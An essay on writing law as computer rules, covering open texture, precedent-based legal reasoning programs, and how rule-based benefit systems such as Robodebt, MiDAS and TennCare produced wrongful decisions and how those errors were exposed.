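An encoder can replace the vague word with something measurable, such as an annual heating bill above £1,500, and so make the judgement once, in advance, for every claimant. In one respect this is the easiest treatment to audit, because anyone can read the threshold and check it against the bills. But a pensioner who can't afford to turn the heating on would not qualify, while one whose bill is high because she leaves the windows open would.

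According to Bench-Capon's summary of his early paper with Sergot on open texture, the two rejected such proxies because they thought a proxy imposed an interpretation that nobody had justified and that adjudicators might well not follow. The objection depends on who chooses the proxy. Parliament can replace "hard to heat" with a figure for the heating bill, and that figure is then the law, however crude. But when a programmer makes the same replacement, the program applies a different law from the one Parliament passed, and the figure's precision makes the substitution easy to overlook.

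They were even more dismissive of fuzzy logic and probabilities. A fuzzy system might assign 0.7 to the claim that Peter's house is hard to heat. They argued that nobody had a sensible way to choose such numbers, and that "the appearance of precision and the appearance of generality are spurious". Somebody would also have to decide how high the number must be for payment, which is the same as choosing a threshold for the bill, except that fewer people would understand it.

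### Adding rules from past decisions

Another possibility is to keep the vague term and add rules drawn from earlier decisions:

```
Y is hard to heat   if someone over eighty lives in Y
Y is hard to heat   if Y has solid walls
                       and Y is poorly insulated
```

Sergot and colleagues described this approach but deliberately avoided it in the citizenship program. It relies on the judgement of the person who reads the decisions and turns them into rules. Others can audit that judgement fairly well if each rule cites the decision it came from, because a lawyer can read the decision and object to the rule.

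Popple saw that the new rules usually contain new open-textured terms. "Poorly insulated" is more specific than "hard to heat", but it has borderline cases too. Tyree adds that under English-style precedent, a court's interpretation of a word in one statute is not valid authority for the same word in another, so an encoder can't simply reuse a rule about insulation from housing law.

The result also depends on what the engine does when no rule applies. If Peter is seventy and lives in a draughty caravan, an engine that uses negation as failure concludes that the caravan is not hard to heat. But past decisions give only some of the ways a home can qualify. Bench-Capon and Visser describe work by Uri Schild in which, if a case meets none of the conditions, the program treats the answer only as not established. Both systems can have the same rules, so someone who reads only the rules can't tell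 whether the caravan leads to a refusal or a referral.

Schild later added rules for when a concept does *not* apply. If no case can satisfy both the rules for and the rules against, the program answers the clear cases and gives no answer for the rest. If a case can satisfy both, the program can present an argument for each side.

Bench-Capon and Sergot had argued for the adversarial version. They wanted the program to produce every argument it could find for and against "hard to heat", and initially left the user to choose between them. This is better than asking for a bare "yes", because the user sees the reasons that a claimant's representative and the authority might give. Henry Prakken later automated some of the choice for conflicts between statutes, using three legal principles: a more specific law beats a general one, a later law beats an earlier one, and a higher authority beats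 a lower one. These principles can conflict, for instance when a local by-law is more specific than a national statute. They are also little help with Peter's caravan, where the arguments come from the facts of past cases.

### Arguing from factors

HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, reasoned directly from past cases in American trade secrets law. It compared cases along dimensions, such as how many people the owner had told the secret. A change along a dimension makes one side's case stronger or weaker. If an owner who had told ten people won, an owner who had told six is in at least as good a position on that point, but one who had told eleven is in a weaker position. CATO, a later program by Ashley and Vincent Aleven, used factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side.

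Both programs generated arguments in three steps. One side cites a precedent that resembles the new case. The other points out differences or cites a precedent that went the other way. The first side then plays down the differences or distinguishes the opposing precedent. The programs stopped there, and the user had to judge which argument was better.

The heating benefit can show how such reasoning works. Suppose adjudicators recognise four factors. Uninsulated walls and an exposed site favour the claimant, while a modern boiler and a small floor area favour the authority. There are two earlier rulings:

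- Alder Cottage had uninsulated walls, an exposed site and a modern boiler. The adjudicator found it hard to heat.
- Birch Court had uninsulated walls, a modern boiler and a small floor area. The adjudicator found it not hard to heat.

Peter's house has all four factors. His representative cites Alder Cottage, which shares three of them. The authority replies that Alder Cottage was not small, and cites Birch Court, which was small. The representative answers that Birch Court was not exposed.

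There is a strict test for whether a precedent settles the matter. Write F for the set of factors that favour the claimant and A for the set against. A precedent that the claimant won settles a new case in the claimant's favour if

F(precedent) ⊆ F(new case)  and  A(new case) ⊆ A(precedent)

In words, the new claimant has everything that helped the earlier one and nothing extra against them. For a precedent that the authority won, F and A swap. Peter's house fails both versions of the test. Compared with Alder Cottage, its small floor area is an extra point against him, and compared with Birch Court, its exposed site is an extra point for him.

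Suppose two officials visit and agree about the walls and the boiler, but disagree about whether the house is "exposed" or "small".

| How the official describes the house | What the precedents settle |
|---|---|
| Exposed and small | Nothing |
| Exposed, not small | Hard to heat (Alder Cottage) |
| Small, not exposed | Not hard to heat (Birch Court) |
| Neither | Nothing |

Anyone can check the right-hand column by comparing the lists, but nothing in the precedents or the test can check the left-hand column. An official who thinks that a row of trees shelters the house will refuse Peter, and one who thinks that a spare bedroom makes it more than small will pay him. Each decision would come with a correct argument from a real precedent. The program has replaced one vague question with four narrower ones, which helps because people can argue more productively about trees and bedrooms than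 about "hard to heat". But two of the four are still vague. People also chose the list of factors, so the damp that Peter complains about most will have no effect if nobody included it.

Dimensions reduce this problem where there is something to count or measure. The number of people an owner told is easier to check than whether the owner "disclosed the secret", although somebody must still decide whether to include an employee who promised confidentiality.

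Australian researchers tried a more numerical method in FINDER, a program about who owns lost property after someone finds it. Popple explains that an expert chose the important cases and the attributes that mattered, but the program set the weight of each attribute from how much it varied across those cases. It then found the nearest precedent and the nearest one with the opposite result, and listed how each differed from the new case. A lawyer can easily use those lists, but the weights are harder to defend in court, because variation across a handful of old cases is not a legal reason for treating one fact as more important than another.

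The program mentioned earlier that predicted European Court of Human Rights rulings worked from the text of judgments, so nobody had to assign factors by hand. This removed the step that is hardest to audit in CATO, but it also removed the arguments from precedent that a lawyer could have checked.

Later researchers tried to model the choice between two good arguments. Bench-Capon's example is *Pierson v Post*, an American case in which Pierson killed a fox that Post was hunting with hounds. The majority gave the fox to Pierson because a rule requiring physical capture is clear, while the minority favoured Post because they thought fox hunting was socially useful. In a value-based model, each argument promotes a value, and an argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. Pierson wins if clarity ranks above usefulness, and Post wins if the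 order is reversed. The ranking makes the judgement explicit, so people can ask which precedent supports it. Such a model could resolve the conflict between Peter's precedents when his house is both exposed and small, but the result would still depend on somebody having described the house correctly.

### Can we separate the clear cases?

A builder might accept all this and have the program handle only questions with clear answers, leaving the rest to people. Bench-Capon and Visser say that people who want to build practical systems usually respond this way, and they trace the division of cases into "easy" and "hard" to work by Anne Gardner in 1987. Surden similarly advises automating only areas of law with little discretion, but he would choose whole areas in advance.

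Hart's argument supports this approach. According to Schauer, Hart thought that sceptics about legal rules were obsessed with difficult appeal cases and therefore badly underestimated how often the law gives a plain answer. Karl Llewellyn, one of the sceptics, admitted that litigated cases were unrepresentative. He said they bear the same relation to ordinary disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". Groothuis's results for the Dutch housing benefit system are good evidence for the same view.

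Critics reply that deciding which questions are clear is already legal interpretation. Diver writes in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that any rule can be formalised, so successfully formalising one doesn't show that it was suitable, and he asks who gets to decide. He also cites Leith's argument that legal knowledge "cannot be partitioned off into neat blocks", because statutes depend on case law, general principles and how lawyers and courts behave.

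Tyree gives the example of a New Zealand statute that used the words "every person shall". Few phrases look more determinate, and an encoder would naturally make the rule apply to every person. The New Zealand Court of Appeal held that it did not apply to solicitors. Tyree says this did not greatly surprise lawyers who knew the field. However, someone with only the text would have classed the provision as easy.

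*Riggs v Palmer*, an American case from 1889, shows the same danger with no vague word involved. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that New York's statute on wills, taken literally, gave him the property, but the court refused to let him have it. A program that applied the statute literally would have awarded him the inheritance, and every fact in its trace would have been true.

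Some critics go much further. Popple reports that Moles, one of Leith's allies, considers all legal concepts open-textured, including those such as "corporation" and "security" that McCarty had treated as straightforward in TAXMAN. But even if every word could be doubtful in some imaginable case, it may not be doubtful in the case an official is deciding. Waismann himself said that the actual use of "gold" may not be vague. Similarly, no theory of language gives an official a reason to doubt that a claimant born in 1940 is over 65.

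The better objection is that whether a rule is clear depends on the facts it is applied to. "Vehicle" is clear for a car and unclear for roller skates, so nobody can sort provisions into clear and unclear ones before knowing what cases will arise. The Heating Addition has the same problem with "normal residence", which is obvious for Peter at 23 Acacia Avenue but unclear for a pensioner who spends alternate months with each of her daughters. Surden recommends choosing areas of law where such cases are rarer, but that doesn't help the program detect one, because the form has a box for an address and both pensioners will fill it in.

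A lack of litigation is also ambiguous evidence that a phrase's meaning is settled. *The challenge of open-texture in law* proposes measuring how open-textured a legal text is, to help judge whether encoding it is feasible. One influence it includes is the resources people bring to challenging a word's definition. If that is right, a phrase in tax law may look uncertain because companies pay lawyers to dispute it, while an equally loose phrase in benefits law looks settled because hardly any claimants can afford to.

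The separation is therefore defensible if people treat it as an estimate and keep testing it. They can send a random sample of "easy" cases to an experienced adjudicator who hasn't seen the program's answers, and record who classified each provision as clear and which cases that person had in mind. The sample will reveal common kinds of mistake but will probably miss the pensioner with two homes. The form therefore also needs a space where she can explain that neither address is quite right, and an official needs to read her explanation before the program produces a decision.

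## Why did readable rules produce wrong decisions for thousands of people?

The Dutch housing benefit system made about a million decisions a year by explicit rules, and Groothuis found no errors of content in her sample. Other governments automated decisions the same way and harmed people on a large scale. Six cases are well documented: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud system MiDAS, the systems that decide who gets public benefits in Colorado and Tennessee, a formula for home-care hours in Arkansas, and a program that assigned children to schools in Gothenburg, Sweden. People had chosen the rules in all six, and most of the harmful rules could be stated in a sentence or two.

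### Averaging a year's pay

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Australian law sets many benefits fortnight by fortnight, so people on benefits report what they earned in each one. The tax office held only the totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. A program compared the two sets of figures, and where they didn't match, the benefits agency asked the person to explain, sometimes about jobs they had left years before. If they couldn't produce payslips, the agency in effect applied this rule:

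```
X earned A in fortnight F
   if X's employer reported income of T for the year
   and A is T divided by 26
   and not [X has proved different earnings for F]
```

Suppose Carla earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, so the rule assigns her 1,000 in every fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight for someone with no income, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150.

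| | What happened | What the rule assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due for each fortnight | 600 | 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 175 |
| Benefit due for all 13 fortnights | 7,800 | 2,275 |

Carla reported her earnings truthfully and received the right amount, but averaging leaves her with a debt of 5,525 dollars. Her earnings for the year add up to the same total with or without averaging. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is steady all year, but most people who move on and off benefits have pay that varies.

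Robodebt could pass three of the four checks and still produce Carla's debt. The employer's annual figure was right, the program divided it correctly, and the code did what officials intended. But the reading of the law was wrong, because the benefit depended on what a person earned in a given fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of that. The "and not" condition also wrongly put the burden of proof on the recipient. The government had to establish a debt before demanding it, but the rule treated a lack of payslips as proof of one.

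Anyone could understand this rule, and several people objected to it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that debts based on averaging had no legal foundation. The government did not appeal, so no court considered the point, and the tribunal did not publish decisions made at his level. When legal aid lawyers took Madeleine Masterton's debt to the Federal Court, the agency recalculated it as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

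Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021. By his account, the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation.

Michigan made a similar mistake. Between 2013 and 2015, its system MiDAS compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with what unemployed people reported for each week. A federal appeals court described the method in a 2019 case, *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*. When the figures conflicted, the program could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned 780 dollars a week for five weeks and then lost their job would seem to have earned 300 a week for all thirteen, and so to have hidden eight weeks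 of income. MiDAS then sent the person multiple-choice questions about whether they had meant to deceive, often through an online account they had stopped checking. Fraud requires intent, which is about as hard to establish as "good character", but the designers had MiDAS treat people as guilty of fraud if they didn't answer within ten days.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud with an error rate of 93%. That rate comes from the state's first review, of about 22,000 findings that the program made with no official involved. A later review of about 40,000 findings put the rate at 85%.

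Both governments took the same shortcut because their wage data covered longer periods than the law used. Comparing the two programs could easily have failed to reveal the mistake, since both would have led to an accusation against someone who lost a job partway through a quarter and then claimed benefits.

### Rules that no legislature passed

Colorado introduced its benefits system in September 2004 to decide claims for food stamps, Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other programmes. Citron's *Technological Due Process* reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law contained. Another refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third cut off food stamps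 for people with past drug problems, contrary to a state statute. Some errors favoured claimants, such as giving food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. In the US Bankruptcy Code experiment, by contrast, the tools tended to be too strict.

Citron took the count from the notes that the state issued with each round of corrections, so it omits any mistakes that nobody had fixed by then. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) uses the number differently, to describe over 900 rules that the same system applied without public consultation, rather than rules that were wrong. The individual examples are more reliable than the total because Citron cites the provision that each rule contradicted.

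The system also asked caseworkers whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar". No federal or state policy called for the question, and it dismayed many caseworkers. Citron imagines a woman of sixty who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, even during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home, and this can increase her food stamps. If the system decides that she is not homeless, the correction depends on whether the caseworker misunderstood the facts about her sister, the programmers excluded anyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging affected the result.

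A trace of the facts and rules behind each decision would distinguish them at once, but the Colorado system didn't keep one. Citron reports that the system's designers could have included one and chose not to. The system therefore lacked one of the main advantages that Sergot and colleagues had claimed for writing law as rules.

When a rule produced the wrong result, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right one, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. This helped claimants but put false facts into the system, so even a perfect trace of a decision would have listed invented facts. Once programmers repaired a rule, any invented fact left in a file could have caused a new error. A state audit found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Citron estimates that the system made hundreds of thousands of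 wrong decisions and calculations in total.

Gothenburg's mistake was much simpler. In spring 2020 the city used a program to place children in schools. Under Swedish law, the placements should have depended on the parents' choices and on walking distance. The program instead minimised straight-line distance, which ignored the large river that runs through the middle of the city. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation and whose son was one of the children, describes the result in an article for FEPS, a Brussels think tank (2025).

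For example, a girl on the north bank might live 800 metres in a straight line from a school on the south bank, but six kilometres from it by the nearest bridge. A school on her own side is 1.5 kilometres away on foot. The program assigns her to the school across the river. She takes a place that a child on the south bank needed, so the program assigns that child to another school, and so on. Several hundred children went to schools on the wrong side of the river, and about 700 had to complete junior high school at the wrong school.

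We can't tell from this account whether officials misread the law or someone entered the wrong kind of distance. Either the first or the second check could therefore have failed, with the same result for the children's journeys.

### True answers and wrong results

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses use their judgement to decide how many hours of care disabled people should receive at home. Nurses still assessed people, but a formula used the answers to place each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

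Calo and Citron describe how the formula reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". This was true in a way, since the foot was gone. The designers presumably meant to record the absence of sores and infections, and hadn't considered a person without the foot. This is open texture in a form field, and checking the facts or the arithmetic would not have caught it. Calo and Citron write that the change harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients, but they probably mean nearly half of those in the home-care programme, since most people on Medicaid don't need such care.

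Formulas of this kind also contain policy choices that look technical. Paul and Weil, in *Comments on Medicaid administration technology*, compare two ways of scoring the same standard assessment of 236 questions. Washington, DC, counted 32 questions towards eligibility, none of them from the section on cognition. Missouri proposed to count five of the ten cognition questions, with one possible answer worth 18 points, enough to qualify a person automatically. Someone with severe dementia who can still wash and dress could qualify under Missouri's proposal and fail in Washington, DC, with identical answers. Both scoring rules are easy to read, and a reader who knows the subject can object to leaving out cognition. But comparing the rule with the statute won't settle the matter if the statute only requires the authority to assess need.

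Tennessee's automated system made errors mostly in how it placed people into categories. In 2019, the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, began using the system, which was built by the consulting firm Deloitte. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) explains how it worked and what went wrong. Programmers turned "business rules" into an algorithm that could decide cases overnight without an official. A person qualifies by fitting any one of dozens of categories, so a system that overlooks one can refuse someone who is entitled to coverage.

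Michael Hill qualified as a "disabled adult child". This category covers people who became disabled before the age of 22 and later lost a federal disability benefit because they began to receive Social Security through a parent. By law, TennCare must ignore that Social Security income when it decides whether they are eligible. When TennCare moved Hill's records to the new system, the system put him in a different category, called Pickle after an amendment to federal law. In that category, TennCare ignores only certain cost-of-living increases. The following figures are invented, but the calculation has the same form.

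| | Pickle | Disabled adult child |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly Social Security income | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Amount ignored | 300 | 1,500 |
| Amount counted | 1,200 | 0 |
| Limit | 950 | 950 |
| Result | Refused | Qualifies |

The system correctly determined that Hill's income was too high for Pickle, but it failed to identify that he qualified in the other category and began to end his coverage. For several months it also failed to consistently load the information that would have prompted a check for Pickle, and staff had to search elsewhere for the markers that identified disabled adult children, but did not always do so. The failures therefore involved both the code and the facts. The court found that TennCare often had the necessary information, even if the eligibility system didn't.

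Other failures had little to do with eligibility law. The old system had given DiJuana Davis's family the same case number as another family, and the new one merged the two. TennCare sent her letters to the wrong address, received no reply and ended coverage for her and her five children. She had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved.

If-then rules also produced the letters. When a condition held, the system added a particular passage to a template. Every letter that ended someone's coverage included this sentence: "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." The court held that such statements were misleading because the system sometimes hadn't considered all the categories. An engineer could have confirmed that the sentence appeared whenever it was supposed to, but checking whether it was true would have required comparing the letters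 with what the eligibility rules had done.

### Who found the faults

People outside the agencies did most of the work of exposing these errors, usually after noticing a result that made no sense.

| System | How long it lasted | Who exposed it | What correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Recipients, tribunal members and legal aid lawyers | Two test cases, two settlements and a royal commission |
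| MiDAS | 2013–2015 | Claimants, their lawyers and state auditors | A review of past cases, refunds and a 20-million-dollar settlement in 2022 |
| Colorado | 2004–2007 for the errors Citron counted | Caseworkers, patients, auditors and lawyers | Hundreds of separate corrections to the rules |
| Arkansas | 2016–2018 | Recipients and Legal Aid of Arkansas | Cases in federal and state courts |
| Tennessee | From 2019, with some repairs in 2020 | Enrollees and the Tennessee Justice Center | A class action begun in 2020, with remedies undecided after the 2024 ruling |
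| Gothenburg | One round of placements, with effects lasting years | A parent, then the city's auditors | No correction in time for about 700 children |

Individual appeals didn't do this job well, even when people won them. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ending or renewing coverage and resolved 74,629, or 84%, in the person's favour without a hearing. Many probably succeeded because somebody sent in a missing document, so 84% is not the program's error rate. But it should have prompted someone to ask what was going wrong before the appeals. TennCare had no means of identifying the people whom the system had sorted into the wrong household, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

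Johnny Walker had received a federal disability benefit since he was 17, which automatically entitled him to Medicaid. TennCare ended his coverage in July 2019, closed his appeal because it was late, and then refused his new application, saying he fit no eligibility category. On 10 October the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal aid group, wrote to TennCare's chief lawyer. TennCare admitted the mistake the next day. Walker's coverage was restored, but the letter did not restore anyone else's.

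In Masterton's case, the agency similarly reduced her debt to zero but continued to average other people's income. An agency that quickly gives way to anyone with a lawyer can avoid a ruling on a bad rule and keep applying it to everyone else. *System Errors and Due Process*, an article on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes this as a general weakness. Judges don't usually oversee whole systems, because outside class actions they deal with one case at a time.

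Kronblad tried to avoid this problem in Gothenburg by asking the court to rule on the program instead of on her son's placement. She had inferred the program's rule from a list of actual placements. The court required her to prove what was in the code and that the city had applied it unlawfully. She had emailed the city about 20 times asking for the algorithm but never received it, so she lost. About a year later, after press coverage, the city's auditors examined the system and confirmed her analysis.

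Even a successful class action can be slow, as the Tennessee case shows. In August 2024 the court ruled against the state after a trial, writing that poor and disabled people "should not require luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get what the law gives them. The next month the parties agreed that this ruling was neither final nor open to appeal (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment*, 2024). According to the Tennessee Justice Center, the court ordered them to mediate and will hold a hearing on remedies if mediation fails.

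Similar errors continue in other systems. In 2025, Michigan wrongly refused Medicaid to Marie Noon because of an error in its eligibility system, which is separate from MiDAS (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*). Noon is a former bank manager who describes herself as "tech-savvy", but she needed months to get the decision reversed and several times wanted to give up. Presumably many people with less experience of paperwork do give up, and nobody records their cases as errors.

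Responsibility is hard to assign too. KFF Health News found that at least 25 states had hired Deloitte to build or run systems that control access to benefits. A Deloitte executive told the outlet that the technology belongs to the states, which direct its operation and make the policy decisions. The Tennessee judgment partly supports him, because the court found that a TennCare official had the final say on the system's design. But a state that relies on a contractor to turn its policy into code may not know when the code differs from the policy.

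### What happened when people could see the rules

A defender of rule-based systems could fairly object that these cases are weak evidence about the kind of system Sergot and colleagues proposed. Most of the six were closed software belonging to an agency or its supplier. Nobody had arranged the rules to follow the statute section by section, the people affected couldn't read them, and Colorado's system kept no trace.

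Where people did see the rules, they were able to find specific errors. In Colorado, the correction notes were specific enough for Citron to match individual mistakes with individual provisions. In 2005 Deloitte, which had reviewed the system but not built it, listed 175 separate defects in the Medicaid rules table alone. In Arkansas, lawyers questioned officials and the formula's designer in court. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the litigation exposed two definite errors. The software company had used a version of the calculation that didn't account properly for diabetes, and somebody had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly reduced the hours of the people affected. Someone who knows about such errors can correct the formula and identify everyone it harmed.

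Something similar happened in New York City with a program that interpreted mixtures of DNA rather than applying legal rules. The city refused to disclose the code to defendants until a federal judge ordered it to. Outside experts then found serious flaws, and the medical examiner's office stopped using the program.

Missouri published its proposed scoring formula for home care in late 2018, before using it. Advocates applied the formula to information from people already receiving care, and Paul and Weil report that 66% of those people would no longer have been eligible. Elsewhere in their comments, they make the weaker claim that the 66% were at risk of losing some or all of their benefits. After further public testing, the state paused the plan in 2021, and when Paul and Weil wrote, nobody had lost benefits because of it. In Arkansas, by contrast, people learned what the formula did when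 their carers' hours were cut.

Missouri is the best evidence here for the value of readable rules, but studying the points for each answer alone would not have revealed that two thirds of current recipients would fail. The advocates also needed data on real people, and enough time to compare the rule with that data before the formula took effect.

Robodebt shows that openness is not enough. Its central rule was division by 26, and government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, yet it ran for years. Newspapers reported in May 2005 that Colorado's system was denying Medicaid to women with cancer, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. Explicit rules made the fault easy to identify and apparently easy to repair, but someone with authority over the system still had to decide to repair it.

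### What an audit needed besides readable rules

Access has to include both the rules and the data. With the code alone, Kronblad could have shown that the city used straight-line distance, but not how many children it had sent across the river. With only the list of placements, she could infer the rule but couldn't prove it to the court. Hill's lawyers needed his records from before and after the conversion, because either set would have looked consistent by itself.

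An audit also needs people who understand both the law and the program, and such people are scarce. Officials in Arkansas admitted in court that they didn't know how their system worked. They and their partners also admitted that they often lacked the expertise to detect the errors the litigants had found. A systems analyst told Citron that even if Colorado had published its code, deciphering it would have taken a lot of time and money. An official who can't evaluate a program is also likely to defer to its answers.

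Citron argues that American courts undervalue such expertise because of how they weigh its cost. Under *Mathews v Eldridge*, a Supreme Court decision from 1976, a court deciding whether someone is owed an additional safeguard considers how much is at stake for that person, how far the safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Suppose an expert charges 50,000 dollars to examine a benefits program, and the claimant stands to lose 3,000. If the expert's evidence makes a correct decision 20 percentage points more likely, it is worth about 600 dollars in that case, and a court would refuse it. But if the same faulty rule applies to 10,000 people, correcting it is worth about 6 million. In general, the comparison for one case is

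p × V against C

while the comparison for the whole program is

N × p × V against C

where p is the improvement in the chance of a correct decision, V is what each person stands to lose, C is the cost of the expert and N is the number of people under the rule. An ordinary hearing costs roughly the same each time, so multiplying by N increases both sides. An expert has to find a fault in a program only once.

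The argument makes a convincing case for audits, but it assumes that once an expert exposes a faulty rule, the agency corrects it for everyone. Robodebt shows that an agency may correct one person's debt instead. The 10,000 people benefit only if a court can order a change to the rule or the agency chooses to change it.

In several of these cases, the courts ruled on procedure and did not address the content of the rule. An Arkansas state court struck down the home-care formula in 2018 because the agency had not properly notified the public of the change. (Calo and Citron credit a federal court with stopping it, but the rulings they cite against the formula are from state courts.) The 2018 ruling helped the people who had lost care, but it did not establish how many hours of care someone with cerebral palsy needs. The agency could in principle give proper notice and adopt the same formula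 again.

Ho and colleagues conclude that benefits agencies can't rely on a few plaintiffs to tell them whether their systems work. They argue that due process requires agencies to test a system's accuracy before and during its use. Groothuis needed only 200 files and the statute for such a test. For MiDAS, checking a handful of accusations would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 93% of them were false, the chance that five picked at random would all be sound is 0.07⁵, or less than two in a million.

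Sampling works less well for errors that affect a small group. If a fault affects one enrollee in 200, a random sample of 200 files will miss it about 37% of the time. Disabled adult children are a small part of TennCare's 1.7 million members, so an auditor would need to sample each category separately. The sample would also need to include people the system had refused, whose files might therefore not show their correct category.

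The choice of auditor also matters, because a reviewer who accepted that averaging was lawful could have checked every Robodebt case and found the arithmetic correct. To find the error, the reviewer had to go back to the statute and ask whether an annual total could show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

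## Do explanations help people catch a wrong decision?

Most of the people harmed by the benefit systems never saw a trace of the system's reasoning, so those cases can't show whether one would have helped them. Researchers have closely studied the explanations given by MYCIN, the medical program that inspired many legal ones. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program's advice if it could explain its actions. But when the advice is wrong, a good explanation should make people less likely to accept it.

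### What a trace leaves out

As in the citizenship program, users of MYCIN could type "why" to see the rule behind a question. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor asks why three times and sees these rules, slightly shortened here:

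```
Rule 343   Smith is not immunosuppressed
             if Smith is not a compromised host

Rule 395   Smith has not received corticosteroids
             if Smith is not immunosuppressed

Rule 543   E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or Pseudomonas (0.1)
           may be causing the infection
             if the infection is bacterial meningitis
             and there is only circumstantial evidence
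             and Smith is receiving corticosteroids
```

The doctor answers no. The program concludes from Rules 343 and 395 that Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids, although it never asked about them, and so Rule 543 doesn't apply. If the doctor then asks how the program ruled out steroids, it cites Rule 395 and the earlier answer. A doctor who had prescribed steroids for Smith's asthma would see the mistake at once, but the chain of reasoning would look valid to one who had just come on duty.

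A trace also can't show a rule that the encoders left out. Suppose the law on Anna's benefit makes an exception for students with children, and the encoders forgot it. Farah, a full-time student with a baby, is refused. Her trace correctly shows that she is a full-time student and that Rule 2 excludes full-time students, but nothing in it indicates that the exception should have applied.

Refusals are harder to explain than awards. An award needs only one successful route to eligibility, but a refusal means that every route failed, and Tennessee's Medicaid programme has dozens. Even a complete list of failed routes would omit any route that nobody had encoded.

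### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, wrote an essay that April asking why this rule was so hard to understand. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug builds up in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but couldn't justify it, because the system didn't contain this reason.

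People need to know the reason for a rule to judge when to break it. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. For example, doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can stain their developing teeth. A doctor who knows this reason might still give it to a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection that no other available drug would cure.

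What a trace does show can also mislead readers. One MYCIN rule applied to alcoholics over 17. The rule's writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, not because age was evidence about the disease. Clancey explains that numbers like the 0.4 beside E. coli in Rule 543 generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider, though a reader could take them for probabilities.

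Legal rules have an advantage here, because a rule taken from a statute can be labeled with its section. The citizenship program's conclusions included "by section 1.1", so a reader could look up the authority for them. But a citation doesn't explain the rule's purpose. If a program fined Fuller's passenger for falling asleep in the station, its trace could include the right section, and an official would still need to know what the law was for to understand why a judge might let him go.

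Adding the reasons to the rule base is hard. Doctors often couldn't justify the rules they followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. There is also no obvious place to stop, since a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought that people are satisfied once an explanation connects with something familiar. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still helps people remember the sign. So when someone feels they understand a rule, that is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

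By 1993 Clancey no longer saw justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. He preferred a "design rationale", which records how the previous version fell short in use. A similar record would help with law. In Ben's case, a note that the encoders had considered pay before tax and chosen pay after tax would have given a reader a specific choice to dispute.

### Advice that looks objective

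Some users never examine the reasons a system gives. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga report in *Persuasiveness of expert systems* an experiment in which 84 people considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers, even when both gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was presented as an expert system's and written as if-then rules. Readable rules may therefore not invite scrutiny, because their format may make a difficult question look settled.

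*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that Dijkstra later found people still preferred the system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. These results concern how persuasive people found the advice, so we can't infer from them how often a benefits official would approve a wrong decision.

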